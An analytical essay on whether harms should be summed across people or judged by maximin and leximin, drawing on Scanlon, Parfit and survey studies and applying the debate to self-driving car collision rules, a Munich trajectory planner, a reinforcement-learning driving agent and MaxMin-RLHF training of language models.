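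A penalty that adds a fixed amount for each interrupted viewer can't reproduce both judgments. If the amount is above zero, a large enough audience outweighs Jones. If it is zero, the company can do its maintenance during the World Cup final. The weight of an interruption has to depend on the reason for it. Scanlon accepts that deciding which losses are relevant is broadly a moral question, and that this weakens his theory's power to explain right and wrong. It also means that a designer can't determine which losses are relevant from their sizes.

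### Headaches, dust specks and a chain of small steps

Other philosophers defend adding up harms across people even in extreme cases. Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that preventing enough headaches can justify letting one person die. In a 2007 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared fifty years of torture for one person with a dust speck in the eye of each of an unimaginably large number of people, and concluded that the specks were worse.

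Both used a chain of small steps. With the loss scale from 1 to 10, it might run like this:

| People affected | Loss to each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 8 |
| … | … |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 |

Each row seems worse than the one above it, because a hundred times as many people suffer almost as much. If each row is worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then a loss of 1 for 10¹⁸ people is worse than a loss of 10 for one person.

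Maximin avoids the conclusion by rejecting every step, including the step from one person at 10 to 100 people at 9, where almost everyone would agree that things get worse. The summed penalty accepts every step. Anyone who accepts the first steps but not the conclusion has to reject a later one. They could adopt a threshold, such as a rule that no number of losses below 2 can outweigh a single loss above 2. But it is hard to explain why a billion people losing 1.99 should matter less than one person losing 2.01.

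Larry Temkin has questioned whether "worse than" is transitive at all, so that A must be worse than C if A is worse than B and B is worse than C. A view on which smaller losses can add up to outweigh a loss of similar size, but not a much larger one, also leads to judgments that run in a circle. Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, list this inconsistency among the main charges against such views. A person may be able to live with circular judgments, but no numerical penalty can represent them, because the order of numbers is transitive.

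Defenders of adding also say that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about very large numbers. That is a fair point about dust specks, but numbers that large also have little bearing on design. No agent will ever face the bottom row, because 10¹⁸ is more than a hundred million times the world's population. If each step needs only ten times as many people, however, the chain ends with a billion people losing 1 each, which a widely used system could bring about.

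Norcross also argued from speed limits. A much lower limit would save lives, but we don't impose one, largely because it would inconvenience a great many drivers. If that is acceptable, small gains for many people can outweigh some deaths. The comparison works best where the same people share the convenience and the risk, as drivers do. Pedestrians gain much less from the higher limit, and Jones, who is already in pain, gains nothing from the broadcast.

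### The same choice, a hundred times

The strongest objection to maximin doesn't require comparing different people's losses. Suppose that each of 100 people in turn faces a loss of 10, and that an agent can avert it each time by imposing a loss of 1 on each of the other 99. Deciding case by case, a maximin or leximin agent compares 10 with 1 and averts the loss.

| Policy | What each person has lost after 100 cases |
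|---|---|
| Always avert | 99 |
| Never avert | 10 |

Every person loses almost ten times as much as they would have if the agent had left them alone. Each decision was right by the maximin rule, but the sequence violates weak Pareto because a different sequence would have been better for everyone.

The summed penalty compares 10 with 99 in each case and never averts the loss. It succeeds because, over the full round, each person is threatened once and a bystander 99 times, so each person's total loss under either policy equals the total that everybody loses in a single case. The summed penalty also gets smaller groups right. With 11 people, the two policies would be equally good, and with five, averting the loss every time would reduce each person's total loss from 10 to 4.

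Parfit made this argument in *Justifiability to each person* (2003), with a community of just over a million people. We can give one person another year of life, or give each of the others one more minute. A year contains only about half a million minutes, so the extra minutes total about two years, even though each one may seem too trivial to compete with a year. If we make this choice once for each person and always choose the year, everyone gains one year instead of about two. Parfit gives a parallel case with a year or a minute of pain.

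The blog post *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) argues that the choice is wrong even if it arises only once, because the million choices are alike and independent, so if they are wrong together, each is wrong alone. A commenter objected that giving someone fifty doses of Tylenol in fifty minutes is wrong, though giving one dose is not. The post's author replied that a dose is more dangerous after other doses, whereas the value of sparing Bob a year of pain doesn't depend on whether anyone spares Jim.

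That reply deals with the Tylenol, but the commenter also had a stronger point. People's reasons to object to a choice can change with how often it is repeated, even if its consequences are the same each time. Someone who loses a minute once has little to complain about, but someone who loses a minute every day because of the same policy has much more. The argument shows that maximin is a bad policy for repeated choices, but it is compatible with Scanlon's verdict on a single accident.

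The argument also depends on people taking turns at facing the large loss. Suppose the same person faces the loss of 10 in all 100 cases. If the agent never averts it, that person loses 1,000 and nobody else loses anything. If the agent always averts it, the other 99 people lose 100 each. An agent with the summed penalty still lets the loss happen, since 1,000 is less than 9,900, but this policy is now worse for the person who bears every loss. In television, technicians risk electric shocks and viewers don't, so the argument for leaving Jones where he is has little force unless the viewers face similar dangers at work.

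### Counting each person's losses over time

A defender of maximin can reply that the rule should apply to each person's total loss. After 100 cases, the largest total is 99 if the agent always averts the loss and 10 if it never does, so maximin favors never averting it. If the same person is always the one under threat, the largest total is 100 if the agent always averts the loss and 1,000 if it never does, so the rule protects that person. The rule gives better results in both situations than the summed penalty gives in the second.

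Keeping a record of past losses isn't enough to put the reply into practice. In the first case, nobody has lost anything yet. The largest total loss would be 10 if the agent did nothing and 1 if it intervened, so it intervenes. In the second case, the newly threatened person has already lost 1, so the totals to compare are 11 and 2. After k interventions, the next person has lost k, and the agent compares k + 10 with k + 1. Even with perfect records, it intervenes all 100 times, and everyone ends up losing 99.

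The agent also has to look ahead, because the best policy depends on how many cases are coming. Suppose each case threatens a different one of the 100 people. If there are fewer than ten cases, averting every loss keeps the largest total below 10, and if there are more than ten, averting none is best. An agent that misjudges the number of cases can therefore choose the wrong policy from the start. With exactly nine cases, it averts them all. The nine threatened people lose 8 each instead of 10, and the other 91 lose 9 each instead of nothing. The total loss is 891 instead of 90, so counting losses over time brings back the choice that was so hard to defend.

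Foresight still won't help if separate copies of the agent handle the cases. Suppose each of 100 copies decides one case. If a copy expects the other 99 to intervene, the person in its case will already lose 99 because of them. Doing nothing would raise that loss to 109, while intervening would keep everyone's loss at 99, so the copy intervenes. If it expects the others to do nothing, intervening would raise the largest total loss from 10 to 11, so it does nothing. Both patterns are stable, and no copy can move the group from the first, where everyone loses 99, to the second, where everyone loses 10, by changing only its own behavior.

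So the designer has to choose one policy for all the copies. Scanlon likewise assesses the principle that permits an act, since the small effects of many acts can add up to a serious burden on one person. He adds in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* that where people need a shared norm and don't have one, it is not enough to quietly do the right thing alone, and everyone should help establish the norm. For copies of one system, the company that deploys them can set the norm. Establishing one is harder when several companies' agents impose small losses on the same people.

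In practice, the company would have to recognize the same bystander across deployments and keep a running total of what each has lost, which means tracking people who never signed up for the service. It would have to decide when a total resets to zero and whether 99 separate minutes are as bad as 99 minutes in a row. It would also have to forecast who will face which losses. If it can't do these things but has reason to think that people take turns bearing the losses, the summed penalty leads to the same policy without any records.

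### What people choose in surveys

Most of the evidence on people's views comes from questions about medical treatment. Luptakova and Voorhoeve asked a representative sample of the UK population to advise a healthcare system with a limited budget. Each participant chose between curing 100 people of a fatal disorder and curing 100 people of a milder condition. Those who chose the fatal disorder then said how many milder cases the other program would have to cure to be equally good, or that no number would be enough. Luptakova and Voorhoeve analyzed 389 responses.

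In 71% of responses, no number of cures was enough when the milder condition was a nail disease that causes slight discomfort. This fell to 13% when the milder condition was paraplegia. Across both questions, 33% of participants refused to add up the nail cases but were willing to add up the paraplegia cases. 12% were willing to add up both, and 12% refused both, as leximin requires. The remaining 44% fit none of these patterns, mostly because they gave equal priority to two groups of the same size even though one had the worse condition. The 12% who refused both may overstate support for leximin, because someone who refuses to trade lives against paraplegia might still trade them against a condition closer to death.

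Kneer and Viehoff found more resistance to adding up harms across people in their first experiment. They recruited 127 people in the United States and kept the 77 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Participants considered a hospital that could treat either ten patients per quarter with appendicitis, which would otherwise kill them, or a larger number with a cyst on the hand that hurts mildly about once a month. Of the participants, 94% chose the appendicitis patients no matter how many people had cysts. Across this and five other pairs of conditions, 58% refused to add in some pairs but not others, 39% refused in every pair, and 3% never refused.

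The wording may explain part of the gap between 39% and 12%. British participants could answer that some number would be enough but that they didn't know which. American participants had to either type a figure or choose the appendicitis patients whatever the number, so someone who was unsure could easily be counted as a strict opponent of adding.

*The tyranny puzzle in social preferences* reports that in questions about income, too, most participants rejected both absolute priority for the worst-off and sacrificing the worst-off for small gains to many well-off people. It also proves that the dilemma is more severe than earlier work had recognized.

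These answers count against using either maximin or the sum for losses that differ greatly in size, but they leave open where the line between relevant and irrelevant losses lies. Voorhoeve has proposed drawing it by asking what people may refuse to give up for a stranger. You may refuse to lose your legs to save a stranger's life, so paraplegia counts against death, but you may not let a stranger die to avoid a mild migraine, so migraines don't count. Kneer and Viehoff tested whether people's judgments fit this proposal and found no significant correlation between the sacrifices they thought a person could refuse and the losses they were willing to add up.

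Participants in the surveys also chose whom to help, whereas a side-effect penalty concerns losses that the agent causes. People may be less willing to let an agent hurt one person for the sake of many than to let a hospital leave that person untreated. None of the participants faced the repeated version of the choice, so it is unknown whether those who refused to add up benefits across people would keep their answer after seeing everyone end up worse off.

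In one of Kneer and Viehoff's experiments, Ms. Jones and Ms. Smith have received lethal snakebites, and Sally has enough antidote for one of them. If she saves Ms. Jones, she can also give Ms. Jones's husband an aspirin for a headache that would pass in half an hour. Leximin treats the two deaths as tied and breaks the tie by the headache, so Ms. Smith dies. Participants could also have Sally flip a coin. Kneer and Viehoff found that the judgment that such a small benefit shouldn't decide who lives was as robust as the refusal to add up minor ailments. Leximin breaks ties by the next-worst loss, however trivial, which is what kept the delivery robot out of the lane.

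## Self-driving cars that minimize the worst harm

When a self-driving car can't avoid a crash, its software has to determine whom it hits. In 2017 the philosopher Derek Leben proposed that such a car should protect whoever would fare worst. In 2022, engineers in Munich added a maximin term to path-planning software, alongside terms for average risk, equality and responsibility.

### Leben's rule for unavoidable crashes

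*A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben 2017) proposes that a car estimate each person's probability of survival under each action it could take, then pick the action whose lowest survival probability is highest. Leben bases this rule on Rawls's original position, an imagined negotiation in which people agree on rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. He adopts Rawls's assumption that self-interested people in that position would use maximin.

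*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes a car carrying one passenger when four pedestrians stumble into the road. The car will hit the pedestrians even if it brakes, but it can swerve into a wall instead. The last column follows from the post's figures.

| Action | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Lowest probability | Expected survivors |
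|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.97 |

The car brakes because each of the four pedestrians would then have a 0.05 chance of surviving, while the passenger would have only a 0.01 chance if it swerved. On average, braking kills about 2.8 more people than swerving. If the two chances were reversed, the car would swerve. Whether it endangers one person or four therefore depends on a difference of four percentage points, which a car could hardly estimate reliably in a fraction of a second.

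Leben also has a procedure for ties. If two actions have the same lowest probability, the car ignores ("masks") that value and compares the lowest of the remaining probabilities. If the actions remain tied, it chooses at random. In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Geoff Keeling identifies this procedure as leximin. He adds that leximin, given exact probabilities, saves the greater number when the choice is between one person and many.

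Masking may not give the same result as leximin. Suppose the car has to hit either one pedestrian or four others, and anyone it hits has a 0.05 chance of surviving. The survival chances are (0.05, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99) if it hits the one and (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.99) if it hits the four. The first entries tie, so leximin compares the second entries, 0.99 and 0.05, and the car hits one person. But the blog post describes masking as removing every copy of the tied value. Only 0.99s remain in both lists, so the car chooses at random between hitting one person and hitting four.

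In *Ethics for Robots* (2019), Leben calls the rule leximin and describes how an engineer might build it into a car. The car gives each person a harm value based on the speed and angle of the impact and how well a vehicle protects them. In one example, a collision has a value of 10 for the car's passenger and 80 for a cyclist. A car that adds up harms scores this collision at 90, a selfish car scores it at 10, and Leben's car scores it at 80.

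The car then treats its surroundings as a landscape. Its destination is a hollow, each possible collision is a hill as high as the harm to the person it would hurt most, and the car rolls downhill. This is the general formula for a side-effect penalty, using a maximin penalty. Because a hill's height is a single number, the method no longer breaks ties between collisions with the same worst harm, so a collision that harms forty people at 80 each makes a hill no higher than one that harms a single person at 80. Leben accepts that a strong enough pull from the destination can carry the car over a hill, as happens with any penalty that has a finite weight.

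He considers, with some hesitation, multiplying each person's survival probability by their remaining years of healthy life, so that the car would favor people with more to lose. Under maximin, this would instead favor people with fewer years left. In his example, one person has 30 years left and another has 5. If the car must hit one of them, leaving that person with a 50% chance of surviving and the other unharmed, the lowest score is 5 if it hits the first person and 2.5 if it hits the second, so maximin would have it hit the person with 30 years left.

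| Person hit | Value for the person with 30 years | Value for the person with 5 years | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one with 30 years | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| The one with 5 years | 30 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The car hits the person with 30 years left, because that keeps the lowest value at 5. The worst-off-agent formula in *Be Considerate* has the same fault and the same remedy. If the car instead minimizes the larger expected loss of years, it compares 15 with 2.5 and hits the person with 5 years left.

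### Keeling's objections

Keeling's main argument concerns the step from the original position to maximin and relies on the Archimedean property, a standard condition on rational choice under risk. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of C is small enough. People accept this in practice when they drive to a restaurant, because they take on a tiny risk of death for a better dinner.

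Maximin can select a rule that gives almost everyone a much lower chance of survival. Suppose, with invented figures, that one rule would give everyone in a group of a million a 0.02 chance of surviving, while another would give one person a 0.01 chance and everyone else 0.99. People who don't know who they will be have only a one-in-a-million chance of being the person who is worse off under the second rule. Maximin still selects the first rule, because its lowest chance of survival is higher, and it would do so in a group of any size.

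The dispute is older than self-driving cars. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people in Rawls's original position would choose utilitarian rules, because someone equally likely to be anyone does best by maximizing average utility. In *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, Daskal (2015) traces the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls to the continuity axiom, which is closely related to the Archimedean property. A follower of Rawls can therefore reject the axiom and keep maximin.

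That reply is harder to make for Leben than for Rawls. Leben's rule treats a 5% chance of survival as better than a 1% chance, although the person may die either way. The self-interested negotiator is thus willing to weigh the probability of dying in a crash, but not the probability of being any particular person in it. In the blog's example, somebody equally likely to be any of the five people has a 24% chance of surviving if the car brakes and a 79% chance if it swerves. Keeling raises a related doubt. Rawls's negotiators divide up primary goods, which anyone would want whatever their plans. Survival is a primary good, but it isn't obvious that a probability of survival is one too.

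Keeling's other objection is that the rule gives too much weight to the worst-off person, much as maximin did when it made 100 people lose 9 so that one person wouldn't lose 10. Leben answers this kind of objection by saying that any moral rule has counterintuitive results if followed consistently, and that maximin looks less strange to someone who takes the original position seriously. The first point is true but applies equally to rules that would save the four pedestrians, and the second assumes what Keeling disputes.

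Leben relies on the same assumption when he answers critics who say his rule is unfair to careful people. A motorcyclist with a helmet is more likely to survive a crash than one without, so the rule would have the car hit the one with the helmet. Leben replies, surely correctly, that nobody will stop wearing a helmet for this reason, because ordinary crashes are far more common than dilemmas. On fairness, he says that the car doesn't aim at anyone, and that if leximin is the best procedure from the original position, its choice is fair by definition. If Keeling is right about the original position, this defense also fails. The chapter on collisions in *Ethics for Robots* doesn't discuss Keeling's axiom.

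Some engineers think the debate is irrelevant because cars will almost never face such choices. Leben estimates that if self-driving cars were ten times safer than human drivers, the United States would still have about 3,000 fatal crashes a year, though he doesn't estimate how many would involve a choice between victims. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that the cases matter even if they never occur. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which is useful for describing real gases although no gas is ideal. An artificial case can show which features of an action matter morally, and a rule that gives the wrong answer in such a case has probably left something out.

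One of Keeling's cases is a problem for leximin, although he uses it against the view that avoiding harm is all that matters. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. If a self-driving car brakes, the motorcyclist hits the pedestrians and they die. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, only the motorcyclist dies. Keeling thinks the car may brake, because requiring it to kill someone would be too demanding. Leximin on survival probabilities requires the car to accelerate, since that leaves one person with no chance of survival instead of several. A side-effect penalty with a do-nothing baseline would also allow the car to brake, for the same reason that it would leave the transmitter on while Jones gets shocks.

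### A planner with maximin as one of four terms

Most driving involves small risks rather than certain crashes. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that generates many possible paths at each time step and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. It then sorts the paths into validity classes and follows the best-scoring path in the best class available.

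A path drops to a lower class if it exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. For example, the car would not overtake a cyclist in a tight gap if it could stay behind. The cost of a valid path is the sum of a risk cost, a comfort cost and a mobility cost, which rises when the car makes slow progress. If no path is valid, only the risk cost counts.

The risk to road user i is the probability of a collision times the harm it would cause, taken at the moment on the path when this product is largest:

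Rᵢ = max over time of (p × H)

The harm H is a number between 0 and 1 that Geisslinger and colleagues fitted to US crash records, using the probability of a serious injury to measure harm. It rises with the change in a person's speed during the collision, which is larger for the lighter party. If a car of 1,500 kg hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 94% of the closing speed and the car's by about 6%. The model has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for unprotected pedestrians and cyclists.

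The risk cost has four parts:

- Average risk: J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n
- Inequality: J_E = the sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users, divided by the number of pairs
- Worst harm: J_M = (the largest Hᵢ)^γ, where γ is at least 1
- Responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, where each rᵢ is at least 0 and less than 1

The planner combines them with weights:

risk cost = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

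The preprint has J_B instead of J_R in the last term, which would cancel out the average risk, but the accompanying text makes the intended formula clear.

The worst-harm term is the planner's version of maximin, and it ignores how likely a collision is. Keeping an extra meter away from a cyclist lowers the collision probability p but not the harm H, while slowing down lowers H as well. Geisslinger and colleagues include the term so that the planner can distinguish a likely collision with minor injuries from an unlikely fatal one, since both can have the same risk. The exponent γ makes up for the missing probabilities only crudely. With γ = 2, a harm of 0.5 counts as 0.25 and a harm of 0.9 as 0.81, whether the chance of a collision is one in ten or one in a million.

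The responsibility term discounts the risk of people who bring it on themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules. Motor vehicles also get a small share of responsibility for their mass and speed. As the formulas stand in the preprint, the planner can try to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit, although Geisslinger and colleagues say it never does. The average-risk term divides each person's risk by n, while the responsibility term doesn't, so together they multiply Rᵢ by w_B × (1/n − rᵢ). With five road users and a responsibility of 0.3, the factor is −0.1 × w_B, so the sum of the two terms falls as that person's risk rises. Dividing the responsibility term, J_R, by n would solve the problem.

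Geisslinger and colleagues don't recommend any weights, because they think that society should set them and that different countries may want different ones. For their test, they weighted all the principles equally and ran the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded from real roads and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimized only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the team left out the responsibility term.

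Geisslinger and colleagues plot the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners, which both considered risk, reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The risk to the car itself was similar under both, but the ethical planner posed much less risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The team describes this as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the car, in which vulnerable road users gain more than the car loses. The results for harm in simulated accidents were less clear. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, which the team attributes partly to the small number of accidents.

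The test doesn't show what the maximin term contributed. Unlike the selfish planner, the ethical planner counted other people's average risk, penalized inequality and penalized the worst harm. Counting other people's risk could explain the improvement by itself. Running the same scenarios with w_M set to zero would have isolated the maximin term's effect.

### How the equality term rewards extra risk

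Suppose that two road users face risks of 0.1 and 0.3 and bear no responsibility, and that a collision would cause each of them a harm of 0.5. Their collision probabilities are then 0.2 and 0.6. The car now considers a path that raises the first person's collision probability to 0.6 as well and does nothing for the second. With γ and all weights set to 1, the costs are:

| Path | Risks | Average risk | Inequality | Worst harm | Risk cost |
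|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| New | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The planner chooses the new path, even though one person is three times as likely to be hit and nobody is safer. The average-risk term rises by 0.1 and the inequality term falls by 0.2, so the total cost falls whenever w_E is more than half of w_B. With equal weights, w_E is twice that threshold. The worst-harm term doesn't prevent this choice because the harm in a collision is the same on both paths. The maximum acceptable risk doesn't prevent it either, because the highest individual risk is 0.3 on both.

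The threshold is the same for any number of road users if the car raises the risk of the safest one. With equal weights, the planner has an incentive to raise the risk of anyone in roughly the safest quarter, as long as the increase doesn't take that person's risk past the next higher one. This is leveling down, and the planner favors it, as the delivery robot did when its penalty was the spread between losses. A designer could keep the equality term and avoid this by setting w_E below half of w_B.

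The 2,000 scenarios were unlikely to reveal leveling down, because Geisslinger and colleagues plotted the highest risks, and raising the risk of the safest people doesn't add to those. Perhaps the problem seldom arises, because paths that endanger one person often endanger others or slow the car down. To find out, one would have to check whether low risks rose when w_E was positive.

### A learning agent with the same terms

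In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a driving agent called EthicAR. Its cost function keeps the average-risk, inequality and worst-harm terms from Munich but drops the responsibility term. Each weight is 3.33, so in the example above the cost would fall by 0.33 when the first person's risk rose to 0.3.

EthicAR doesn't subtract a fixed multiple of this cost from its reward. It maximizes rewards for speed, progress and smooth driving while keeping the expected total cost under a limit, with a penalty weight λ that rises and falls as the one in *LexiSafe* does:

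reward − λ × (expected total cost − limit)

Costs are close to zero most of the time, so the agent could easily fail to learn from the rare dangerous moments. Li and Okhrin therefore have it replay surprising experiences more often, with a shifting balance between surprises about reward and surprises about cost. The agent also has a memory of recent observations, so it can learn to anticipate what other drivers will do.

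They trained each agent for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, then tested it on 75 others. The "selfish" version counted only the risk to its own car, and a standard agent had no risk cost. The average risks to other road users were:

| Agent | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, no risk cost | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
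| EthicAR, selfish | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |

The ethical version posed the least risk to others at every limit, but the results varied a lot. At a limit of 0.6, the standard deviations were 0.074 for the ethical version and 0.070 for the selfish one, about as large as the averages. The selfish version achieved between 78% and 93% of the ethical version's reduction in risk to others, since a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also protects whoever it would have hit. The ethical version had a lower risk to itself than the selfish one at limits of 0.6 and 0.75, but a higher one at 1.0 (0.031 against 0.025). Li and Okhrin take this as a sign that considerate driving benefits the car too, which the results at the first two limits support.

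In one test scenario, the car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard agent tries to overtake through a narrow gap, while EthicAR stays behind and keeps the highest risk to others at about 0.1. In another, a car turns into EthicAR's path from a side road. EthicAR yields even though it has the right of way, while the standard agent crashes in the same situation.

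Li and Okhrin also trained agents without the selective replay, without the memory, or with a fixed cost penalty in the reward instead of a cost limit. Counting EthicAR's three limits, there are ten comparisons between an ethical and a selfish version of the same agent. The ethical version posed less risk to others in five and more in five. Only the complete EthicAR benefited at every limit, so the way an agent learns seems to matter at least as much as whose risks its cost includes. None of these variants removes the worst-harm term, so its contribution remains unknown here too. Leben predicted in *Ethics for Robots* that a car that adds up harms would have fewer collisions in total, and that his own maximin car might have fewer fatal ones. Neither experiment tests this, because neither includes a car that follows maximin alone.

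### The worst expected loss and the expected worst loss

When outcomes are uncertain, "minimize the largest loss" can have several meanings. A designer can work out each person's expected loss and take the largest, which gives the worst expected loss:

largest over i of E[Lᵢ]

Or the designer can take the largest loss in each possible outcome and average over outcomes, which gives the expected worst loss:

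E[largest over i of Lᵢ]

The worst expected loss can differ from the expected worst loss. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ana or Ben loses 10. Each has an expected loss of 5, so the worst expected loss is 5. But one of them loses 10 however the coin lands, so the expected worst loss is 10. The worst-harm term of the Munich planner is a third measure, which depends only on the worst loss that could happen.

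| Plan | Worst expected loss | Expected worst loss | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss decides who loses 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Both lose 6 for certain | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ana has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 |

If the first two plans are the only options, a car that minimizes the worst expected loss tosses the coin, and one that minimizes the expected worst loss makes both people lose 6. Ana and Ben would both choose the coin toss beforehand, because each expects to lose 5 instead of 6. After the toss, one of them has lost 10 and can complain that nobody needed to lose more than 6. Parfit's case of Tom and Ted has the same structure, and he was willing to choose the option that was worse for both men in expectation.

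Leben's rule uses the worst expected loss, since the car compares each person's probability of death, which is the expected loss of a life. The worst-off-agent formula in *Be Considerate* does the same with levels instead of losses. The Munich planner and EthicAR use each person's expected loss for average risk and inequality, but the worst possible loss for their maximin term. If they used only the maximin term, they would make both people lose 6 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance that Ana loses 10. In practice the average-risk term counteracts this by an amount that depends on the weights.

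None of these systems uses the expected worst loss. The planner couldn't calculate it, because that loss depends on whether people would be hurt in the same outcome, and the planner stores only a separate risk for each road user. If Ana and Ben each have a 50% chance of dying, the expected worst loss is one life when exactly one of them is sure to die, and half a life when they either die together or both survive. A car that minimized the expected worst loss would prefer the second case, although on average one person dies in each. Leben's rule ranks the two cases equally.

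Minimizing the worst expected loss has a more serious problem when many people share a risk. Suppose that one plan is certain to kill one of 1,000 pedestrians, each with the same chance, and another gives a single pedestrian a 0.2% chance of dying. Nobody's risk is above 0.1% under the first plan, so Leben's rule selects it even though someone is sure to die. A single car rarely faces such a choice, but a company that sets the driving style of a whole fleet may face something close to it.

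The planner could switch to the worst expected loss without new data by using the largest Rᵢ in place of the largest Hᵢ. The maximin term would then depend on the chance of a collision as well as the harm it would cause. But it still wouldn't stop the car from raising the first road user's risk from 0.1 to 0.3, because the largest risk is 0.3 either way.

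## Models trained to serve their worst-off group

Neither of the driving experiments tested maximin by itself, but experiments on some language models and image classifiers come closer. Researchers trained these models to improve the score of whichever group the model served worst, and measured how the other groups fared. The models divide benefits among users instead of losses among bystanders, which limits how far the results apply to side-effect penalties.

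### Why only the worst-served group steers the training

Suppose a model serves several groups of users and gets an average score from each, based on that group's preferences. Ordinary training maximizes the average over all users, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Maximin training instead maximizes the lowest group score.

Training consists of many small updates to the model. A small change in one group's score affects the minimum only if that group has the lowest score, so at each step the training program scores every group and updates the model using only the lowest-scoring one.

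If two groups have scores of 4 and 6, an update that changes the scores to 4.1 and 5 counts as progress, although the second group loses ten times as much as the first gains. The second group influences the updates only when its score is the lowest. If the two groups want incompatible things, their scores tend to meet, and the groups then take turns determining the updates.

If the first group's score stays at 4 whatever the model does, that group dominates the training, as Mo and colleagues warned. Language model training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and with the minimum stuck at 4, nothing offsets it. The starting model is then the best one by this objective, so the second group gains nothing.

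### MaxMin-RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to fit a language model to people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. A single reward model averages the preferences of all groups, weighted by group size. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that training with a single reward model must fall short of what would suit a given group best. The minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks.

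Their alternative learns one reward model per group without using group labels. It assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned users, and repeats. It then trains the language model with the maximin procedure above.

The first experiment trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the simulated feedback, 80% of users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority. With maximin training, the reviews were positive and short. But a review can easily be both, so this test gives little evidence of the losses from maximin training when groups want opposite things.

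The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the users and judged the results. For comparison, the researchers trained models with a single reward model on data in which group A outnumbered group B by up to 10 to 1. At 10 to 1, the single reward model predicted group A's choices correctly 71.6% of the time and group B's 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

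The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained model's answer to the original Tulu2-7B's.

| Pair | Group | One reward model, 10:1 | One reward model, 1:1 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55.1 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| 1 | B | 45.1 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | A | 54.0 | 53.7 | 54.5 |
| 2 | B | 46.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| 3 | A | 56.0 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
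| 3 | B | 45.0 | 52.6 | 55.6 |

A figure below 50 means that training made the model worse for that group. This happened to group B in all three pairs when group B was heavily outnumbered. Maximin training raised group B's figure by 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 model, and group A also did slightly better. Across all comparisons, including those at ratios of 2:1 and 6:1, group A did worse with maximin than with a single-reward model in only 3 of 12 cases, by about 1 point at most.

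Most of group B's gain probably comes from balanced data rather than from maximin. Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the separate reward models from evenly split groups, so the fairer comparison is with the 1:1 column. Compared with that column, maximin adds 2 to 8 points for group B. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment also has no model trained on the average of the two separate reward models, so it can't show whether group B benefits from having its own reward model or from maximin.

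The method also has trouble identifying the worst-off group. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers, and its predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding 5 to every reward in group B's model would leave its predictions unchanged, but could turn group B from the worst-off group into the best-off one. A designer could avoid this by measuring each group's improvement over the untrained model, which would serve as a baseline like the one in a side-effect penalty.

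### Later work on groups with conflicting preferences

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem in theory, assuming the designer knows which group each person belongs to. In its example, half the population values options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. If a designer pools everyone's comparisons, every pair of options ties, so a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise. With a separate reward model for each half, maximin chooses B, which gives both halves ½.

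Adding the separate rewards doesn't help here, because each option totals 1. If B were worth only 0.4 to each half, A and C would have the higher total, 1 against 0.8, but maximin would still choose B because A and C each leave one half with nothing. That seems a good tradeoff here, and cases like this make maximin attractive.

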